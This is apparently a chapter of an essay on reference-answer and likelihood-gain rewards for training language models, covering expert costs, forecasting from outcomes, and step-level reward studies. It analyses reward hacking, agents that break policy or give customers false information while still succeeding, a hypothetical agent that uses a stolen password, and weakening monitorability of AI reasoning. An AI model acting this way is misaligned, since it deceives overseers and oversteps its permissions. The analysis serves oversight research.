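A trainer can pay experts for the missing answers, and the price depends mostly on how long they spend. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a medical question-answering benchmark in Bangla, paid annotators 20 taka (roughly 16 US cents) per reference answer, and each answer took two to three minutes to write. *KoBLEX* (2025), a set of Korean legal questions, paid each legal expert about $75 to revise 20 machine-drafted items and evaluate 60 others, which was estimated to take 2.5 hours, or less than two minutes per item.

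Writing references more carefully produces fewer of them. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 62 reference answers. Experts with at least five years of experience drafted them, and at least two other experts reviewed each one. The paper acknowledges that a single reference can't represent every acceptable answer.

AI companies pay for slow work on a larger scale. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes a project in which several hundred contractors made up questions users might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took several hours. Mercor, the company that hired them, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform every week.

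AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared platforms' median advertised pay rates on 4 December 2026 for jobs open to US residents. In law, medicine and finance, they ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. If a reference takes three hours to write, it costs between $72 and $900, and a training set of 50,000 costs between $3.6 million and $45 million. At the rate for the Bangla answers, 50,000 would cost about $8,000.

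Large companies can afford even the higher figure. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) reports that Handshake, another contracting company, has annualised AI-training revenue of nearly $1 billion. But the article describes lawyers, doctors and PhD holders who grade models' answers, so much of that money may pay for judgments rather than references.

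A reference answer written in three minutes may be correct but lacking in detail. More money buys more time and better experts, but it doesn't help with questions that no expert can answer.

### Events that happen later

Some targets are recorded outcomes rather than answers someone wrote. For example, a patient's record eventually shows whether they survived a hospital stay, regardless of what anyone expected. Yang and colleagues classify rewards based on observable consequences separately from rewards based on references. But a recorded outcome can still serve as a reference, because it comes with the task and gives the policy something to predict.

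Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,120 questions about events in the news. The policy saw only articles published before a cutoff date, reasoned about them and stated a probability $p$ that the event would happen. If $y$ is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not, the reward was

$$r = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

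This is the logarithm of the probability the policy gave to what actually happened. Unlike with the log-probability reward, the policy writes the probability out as a number.

Suppose 70% of doctors say that patients with a certain condition will recover, but only 40% of the patients do. The log-probability reward trains the policy to give recovery a probability of 0.70 if the references are the doctors' answers. If the references are the patients' outcomes instead, the average reward is $0.4\log p + 0.6\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the policy gives recovery. This is highest at $p = 0.40$. The average reward is −0.67 for a forecast of 40% and −0.87 for a forecast of 70%, so the policy gets a higher reward by disagreeing with the doctors.

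The inheritance claim is therefore much weaker for outcomes. Its first premise is that the reward is highest when the policy predicts what the writers would write, and outcomes have no writers. The policy can predict an outcome only as well as the available information allows. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, written with the forecasting company Mantic, gives some evidence of this limit. Training on about 10,000 questions raised a model's forecasting score by 7 points when it had research notes and forecasting tools, but by only 3 points without them.

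Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They used a form of the Brier score that squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The model's score improved from 0.247, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, to 0.179. A Qwen model with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

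The same approach works with hospital records. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) made 6,900 questions from 702 admissions. The policy read a patient's notes up to some point in the stay and predicted what the later notes would record. Training lowered its Brier score from 0.199 to 0.145, about the same as GPT-5's. Always predicting the average rate would have scored 0.200, so the model was barely better than that before training.

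These outcomes are free of the limits of human ability only to the extent that human choices don't determine them. A doctor's opinion doesn't affect whether a sputum culture grows bacteria, but it does affect whether a patient receives dialysis. On questions about treatment, the policy therefore learns to predict what doctors do, including their mistakes. The next chapter of a novel is the extreme case. It is an observed outcome, but the author's ability determined what went into it.

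Outcomes also can't directly show which advice is best. If the patient with dizziness stops the tablet and has a stroke, the record doesn't show what would have happened if the patient had kept taking it. A trainer would need clinical trials, or careful comparisons of similar patients, to turn such records into references for advice.

### The supply and reliability of outcomes

Past events are useful for training only if they happened after the model's pretraining data ends, since otherwise the model may have already read how they turned out. Each new model makes some of the older events unusable. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned 1,028 suitable events from the prediction market Polymarket into 3,965 training tasks by asking for forecasts on several dates before each event was settled. Training on these tasks lowered the Brier score (here summed over all possible outcomes)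 on new events from 0.731 to 0.626. Training with only one date per event lowered it to 0.668.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Outcome-based reinforcement learning to predict the future* that a single outcome is a noisy target. A well-founded forecast of 80% will look wrong one time in five. This noise averages out over many questions because it isn't correlated with the policy's mistakes.

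The usual training procedure can interfere with that averaging, however. Ye and colleagues show that dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation changes the forecast that training favours. If $q_k$ is the true probability of outcome $k$ and $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the rewards when $k$ happens, then in large groups the policy's target becomes approximately

$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}.$$

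Suppose an event has a 20% chance and the policy's forecasts are all close to 10%. Under the Brier score, small differences between those forecasts change the reward about nine times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread of the rewards cancels that difference, and the target forecast falls from 20% to about 3%. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme but hardly changed how often the outcome rated most likely occurred. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) also warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

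The theoretical case that this training has no ceiling is stronger than the evidence that it can surpass people in practice. None of the trained models in these studies has yet beaten the best human forecasts. On average, Ye and colleagues' best model gave the true outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the market gave it. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on 2,113 Polymarket questions. It scored 0.254 on 265 new questions (lower is better), just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. Both did slightly worse than always saying 50%, and the market price, which the models could not see, scored 0.189.

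Experiments can provide outcomes too. For *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from machine-learning leaderboards and labelled each pair with the idea that had scored higher. After supervised fine-tuning on these labels, an 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that learned to reason before choosing was less accurate than the fine-tuned model, at 71.35%.

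Those labels required little new computation because other people had already run the experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used over 2,600 records of AI experiments that represented more than 171,000 hours of computation on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 66 chip-hours per result. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) avoids this computation by having a frozen model predict the results of proposed experiments, using records of real ones. The policy's reward then depends on these predictions, which reintroduces a judge that the policy might learn to exploit.

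*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested how serious this problem is in programming, where running the code shows the true result. As a policy trained against a frozen predictor, its predicted reward rose while its real performance fell by 90%. When the researchers kept refitting the predictor on a 10% stream of real results, final performance was six times as high. A modest number of real results may therefore keep an easier-to-obtain signal reliable.

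Reddy M and Karmakar argue that a model cannot game reality and can only predict it. That holds for past events, which the model can't influence. But a deployed model whose forecasts affect people's decisions could also improve its score by making its forecasts come true.

A person or model also has to read the record to determine the outcome. In both of Turtel and colleagues' 2026 studies, Gemini 2.5 Flash used later documents to judge whether each event had happened. It was not given the policy's forecasts, so the policy could not learn to mislead it, but any mistake it made became a false reference.

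### Answers written by models

Models can supply references for almost any question at a small fraction of the cost of experts. For *Writing-RL* (2025), a method for training models to write long texts, a complete set of references from four models cost $608.71 in fees. References from a stronger model can help a weaker one catch up. But the strongest model, which people most need help overseeing, has no stronger model to write its references.

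A compromise is to have an expert check a model's draft. For *MARO* (2026), a system that answers questions about Korean policy reports, a Claude model drafted 100 questions with reference answers and supporting passages. A professor with 30 years of academic experience then checked every item. Experts can sometimes confirm an answer they could not have written, so this may provide references for slightly more tasks. But a reviewer who starts from a plausible draft may miss what it leaves out.

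Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Compute as Teacher*, build the reference answer from the policy's own attempts. The policy answers a question eight times, and a frozen copy of the initial model reads the eight attempts, but not the question, and combines them into one answer. In mathematics, an attempt earns a reward if its final answer matches the combined one. For medical conversations, the frozen copy turns the combined answer into at least five yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4o judges how many of them each attempt meets.

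Different attempts may contain different correct parts. On MATH-500, a Qwen model's combined answer differed from the majority answer on 4.8% of questions and was right in 86.3% of those cases. On about 1% of questions, the combined answer was correct even though all eight attempts were wrong. Accuracy rose from 79% to 80% when the frozen copy read only one attempt and to 85% when it read eight, so most of the benefit came from comparing attempts.

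Training on these targets improved scores over the initial model by up to 30% on HealthBench and up to 33% on MATH-500. In five of six combinations of model and test, the policy eventually outperformed the combined answers it had started with, because better attempts produced better targets. The improvement stopped once the attempts were so similar that there was little left to reconcile.

This method gives up evidence from outside the model. If all eight replies tell the patient to stop the blood-pressure tablet suddenly, the combined reply will probably do so too. The criteria may then require that advice, and the policy will be rewarded for repeating it. These errors come from the policy's own mistakes, so sampling more replies won't average them out. Using the combined reply in a likelihood reward would remove GPT-4o from the training but not fix this problem, since the policy would be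 learning to predict an answer built from its own replies.

### Tasks that nobody has done

No one has written the answer to an open research problem, and no expert can be paid to supply it. A model can propose an answer, but that answer can't serve as the reference because its own correctness still has to be checked. In mathematics, a precise statement of the problem and a proof checker can replace the reference.

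No proof of the conjecture was known, so nobody could have scored that system's reasoning by the probability of a reference proof. A precise statement of the conjecture and a proof checker took the reference's place. Scott Aaronson (November 2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, reports that Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have read and understood it. People had to state exactly what they wanted proved, but didn't have to know how to prove it. References could contribute to such a result only indirectly, by helping a model learn, from solved problems, methods that also work on unsolved ones.

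A proof checker "cannot be flattered", as Reddy M and Karmakar put it, but it needs a formal statement to check. They give an example of a claim that nobody knows how to formalise, which is that a certain drug target is promising. A clinical trial might settle the matter years later, and its outcome would then serve as the reference. Similarly, the open question in bioacoustics will gain a reference if someone answers it. That answer could help train models for other questions, but it would come too late to help oversee a model's work on this one.

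## What a match with the reference does not show

Even with a good reference, a high reward doesn't show how the policy reached its answer. A trace that makes the reference probable may contain false statements, use an unsound method or record actions the policy wasn't permitted to take. Supervisors need to know about these faults even when the answer is right, because a bad method that works on one question may fail on the next.

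### Useful steps and correct steps

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes labels that reflect the value of a step in a trace, meaning its potential to lead to a right answer, from labels that reflect the step's correctness. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the text before it. Later steps build on the error, so it is hard to judge whether they are correct in themselves. The paper therefore labels the whole trace up to each step, so once a trace contains an error, it stays labeled as wrong whatever its final answer.

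Likelihood gain measures a step's value, so it can be high for a false step and zero for a correct step that gives the model no new information about the answer.

### Three ways to reach the reference

Suppose a drug's dose is 2 mg per kilogram of body weight and a patient weighs 154 pounds. The reference answer is 140 mg. A sound trace converts the weight to 70 kg and multiplies it by 2. A trace with cancelling errors converts the weight to 35 kg and multiplies it by 4. In a trace with a recalled answer, the policy immediately writes "140 mg", recalled from a similar question, and then justifies it with the false claim that all adults take this dose. The table gives made-up probabilities for the reference answer, starting at 0.05 with no trace.

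| Trace | Probability after step 1 | Probability after step 2 | Gain from step 1 | Gain from step 2 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.48 | 0.41 | 2.89 |
| Cancelling errors | 0.01 | 0.90 | −1.61 | 4.50 | 2.89 |
| Recalled answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.89 | 0.00 | 2.89 |

All three traces earn the same total. Scoring the steps separately penalises the wrong conversion, but it gives the second error a higher score than any correct step in the table. A human reviewer would reject the whole calculation. The next patient will get half the right dose if the policy makes only the conversion error.

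Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer of a reward wants valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. Training can make such answers common. In one logic test they review, models were supposed to work out the rule behind a set of labels, but the checker looked only at the predicted labels. After training with this checker, one model only listed labels on up to 74% of the hard tasks. A likelihood reward would not have detected this, because a list of the right labels makes the reference very probable.

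When the trace contains the recalled answer, the invented reason doesn't change the reward. Any justification can then add at most $\log(1/0.90)$, or 0.11, so true and false justifications receive almost the same reward. Reading the trace also has limits as a form of oversight. A reviewer would mark the statement about all adults as false, but might well accept a correct calculation that the policy added after recalling the answer, even though the calculation had no part in producing the answer.

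The remaining case involves an agent, a policy that can use tools such as a search engine. Suppose it needs the clinic's dosing guideline. The rules require it to ask a pharmacist for access, but it logs in with another employee's password. Once it has the guideline, the reference answer is just as probable as if it had asked, so the reward is the same. A reviewer would accept the dose but report a security breach.

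### How well likelihood gain agrees with human labels

A defender of the reward could reply that these cases are exceptions. Two errors seldom cancel, and a policy that often converts weights wrongly will usually reach the wrong dose, which makes the reference answer less probable. Over thousands of questions, sound methods would therefore receive more reward on average, even though the reward doesn't check the method.

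Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, develop this argument formally. They assume that every correct step adds information about the right answer, and that once a model reaches a step it has not learned to perform, nothing it writes afterwards adds any. If $X_j$ is the trace after step $j$ and $Y$ is the right answer, the expected likelihood gain equals the information that the step adds:

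$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(Y \mid X_j)] - \mathbb{E}[\log p(Y \mid X_{j-1})] = I(Y; X_j \mid X_{j-1}) \ge 0.$$

Under their assumptions, this is zero from the failed step onwards. The assumptions rule out cases where a second error cancels the first, because the second error would then restore information about the right answer.

Ton and colleagues estimate the gain by training a separate model to predict the final answer from a partial trace. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B had to calculate $3x$, then $2y$, then $3x + 2y$ for numbers up to 100,000. It got the three steps right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time, with average gains of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027. The gain was lowest for the final addition, which was indeed the model's main weakness. However, the second step was the most accurate and had only about a third of the first step's gain, so the gain did not simply track correctness.

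Ton and colleagues also compared the gain with human judgments in PRM800K, the set of labelled mathematical solutions. The average gain was 0.168 for correct steps, 0.058 for wrong steps and −0.011 for steps marked neutral, for example because they were valid but poor. The difference between correct and wrong steps supports the defence of the reward. But the theory predicts no gain from wrong steps, and they raised the reference's probability more than neutral steps did.

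The gain is less dependable for a single step. On a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, Ton and colleagues caught 84% of the wrong steps but also flagged 37% of the correct ones, so their accuracy was 74%. A classifier that used the partial trace to predict whether the final answer would be right was 69% accurate. With the first method's rates, if one step in ten were wrong, about four out of five flagged steps would be correct. A reviewer could use the flags to decide which steps to check first, but not to conclude that a step is wrong.

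Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which introduced PRM800K, labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time in a screening test to qualify. If about 20% of the labels are wrong, as Gupta and Joshi report, even a perfect detector would appear to make many mistakes.

A more recent experiment is much less favourable to the reward. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) used likelihood gains to label the steps of 80,000 mathematical solutions and trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score steps from those labels. When the labels depended only on the right answer, the trained scorer had a ROC-AUC of 0.419 against human labels, which means it ranked correct steps above wrong ones less often than chance would.

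Their remedy is to subtract the average gain for several plausible wrong answers. Write $\Delta_i(y)$ for the amount by which step $i$ raises the log-probability of answer $y$. With $M$ wrong answers $\tilde y_1, \dots, \tilde y_M$, the score is

$$r_i = \Delta_i(y^\star) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Delta_i(\tilde y_m).$$

Suppose a step raises the log-probability of the right answer by 1.2 and that of the wrong answers by 1.5 on average. Its likelihood gain is positive, but its score under this formula is −0.3. The step makes the model more likely to give an answer of the expected kind without pointing it to the right one. With this subtraction, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.765. Using the scorer to choose the best of eight solutions gave 50.4% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 41.6% for the scorer that used only the right answer.

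Differences in method may explain why the two studies disagree. Ton and colleagues trained their model to predict answers and gave it the whole trace so far, while Lee and colleagues used a general base model and, according to their formula, gave it the question and one step at a time. Lee and colleagues' test also counts every step after the first error as wrong. Late steps often contain numbers close to the final answer, so they could have high gains even when they build on a mistake.

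Lee and colleagues describe the poor result as reward hacking, but they did not train a policy on either score, so it is unclear how much harm the plain gain would do in training. Their remedy suits short answers, for which a model can easily produce wrong alternatives. For the patient who asks about dizziness, someone would first have to write plausible but wrong replies and decide that they are wrong.

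Direct labels of correctness still have an advantage for finding mistakes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that the best overall scorer at locating the first error had learned from additional large-scale labels for individual steps. But these scorers can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against such a scorer, and 43% of the policy's reward gain disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses.

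Even usefulness can be hard to label. *PRO-Step* (2026), which presents a method for training agents that search for evidence, compared one model's labels with a frontier model's. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for whether a reasoning step added useful information. Reasoning steps made up 10% of the comparison, so the last figure is uncertain.

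### Agents that act over many turns

Likelihood gain is attractive for training agents because a single task may involve many searches, and a reward for the final answer gives the policy no training signal when every attempt fails. *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by rewarding each turn, in which the agent reasons, searches and reads the results.

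After each turn, the IGPO procedure adds a sentence stating that there is now enough information to answer, inserts the reference and computes its probability. If $h_{\le t}$ is the record of the attempt up to turn $t$ and $\bar\pi_\theta$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, the reward for a search turn is

$$r_t = \bar\pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, h_{\le t}) - \bar\pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x, h_{\le t-1}).$$

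IGPO scores the final turn with F1, which combines the share of the agent's answer's words that are in the reference with the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. It then subtracts the mean of all the turn rewards in the group from each reward and divides by their standard deviation. The advantage for each turn is the sum of these values from that turn to the end, so an early search also gets credit for what it makes possible later.

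Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with Google search and up to ten turns per question. The table gives the average F1 over seven sets of factual questions.

| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Likelihood gain only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both | 47.6 | 58.7 |

The combination helped the smaller model most, probably because it more often failed every attempt. Wang and colleagues argue that training on likelihood gain alone would have collapsed if the policy could exploit that gain. The result shows that the gain can improve answers on its own, but not that the agents reasoned correctly or used reliable sources, because the researchers measured neither. Apart from F1, they measured improvement per training token and the fall in the model's uncertainty about the reference, which is close to the reward. In Yang and colleagues' terms, these experiments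 evaluate the policy's capability but not the fidelity of its feedback.

A theoretical analysis by Wang and colleagues links higher turn rewards to fewer accumulated errors. However, it assumes that the expected reward a turn can receive falls as the agent's text reveals less of its underlying thinking. For oversight, that assumption itself needs to be tested.

The experiments also had no forbidden documents, so they could not show whether an agent would break rules to find an answer. The formula suggests it might. Two attempts to find the dosing guideline could both raise the reference's probability from 0.10 to 0.80 and end with a perfect answer. In one, the agent uses the stolen password and earns 0.70 in a single turn. In the other, it asks for access, which earns nothing, and then earns 0.30 and 0.40 from two searches.

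Each attempt earns 1.70 in total, including 1.00 for the answer. But IGPO subtracts the mean turn reward, 0.57, once for every turn, so the longer attempt loses more. The advantage is about +1.54 for using the password and about −1.54 for asking permission, so training would make the agent less likely to ask. A short attempt that followed the rules would benefit equally, so the method favours brevity rather than misconduct. But many rules add a step, and a request for permission seldom contains information about the answer.

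Later methods compute or use the gain differently but still derive it from the reference. *A²TGPO* (2026) uses the policy's own probabilities, while *CIGPO* (2026) uses those of a frozen copy of the initial model, which would still give the stolen guideline the same score.

Studies of customer service agents suggest that they often break rules while reaching correct outcomes. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models on simulated airline and retail tasks in which an agent must follow a written policy. Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a violation. When only attempts without violations counted as successes, no model succeeded in all four attempts on more than 24% of the tasks, compared with up to 58% when only the outcome counted. The violations included giving customers false information and taking forbidden actions. GPT-5, one of the models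 tested, also judged what counted as a violation, although the researchers examined 131 cases by hand.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had earned a perfect outcome score. Some were minor, such as writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message. Neither study trained agents with a reference-likelihood reward, so the figures show what an outcome check can miss, but not the effects of such training.

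A trainer can address some of this with a separate check on the agent's actions. A program can verify from an access log whether the agent used someone else's password, even if no program can verify whether its medical advice is good. Other requirements, such as applying the evidence properly, need judgment. *FaithMed* (2026) scores each step of medical reasoning with criteria for asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the case and assessing the result. It compares each step with others that the policy took after seeing similar evidence. This is much closer to what a doctor would look for, but it again depends on a judge.

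### When there is less reasoning to read

Human reviewers also can't check a policy's reasoning unless the policy writes it down. In the experiments by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, reasoning traces for long answers shrank to a few words. A reviewer could not have found the cancelling errors or the invented reason in traces that short. An agent's searches and logins stay on record regardless of what it writes, so the reviewer could still discover the stolen password.

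A policy that writes a short trace may still have done a lot of reasoning, because models can do more and more of it without writing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured this with mathematics problems in tests it published in December 2026. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for the earlier models tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that they had expected some of these properties to weaken more slowly.

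These tests did not involve reference-likelihood rewards, but the trend makes such rewards less able to keep reasoning visible. If the policy can work out an answer internally, it already gives the reference a high probability without a written trace. The reward then provides little incentive to write anything useful, as with a memorised reference.

Computing the probabilities with a weaker, frozen model might preserve some of this incentive, because the policy would have to write down what the weaker model could not derive. But a trace that only states "140 mg" would still earn nearly the full reward.
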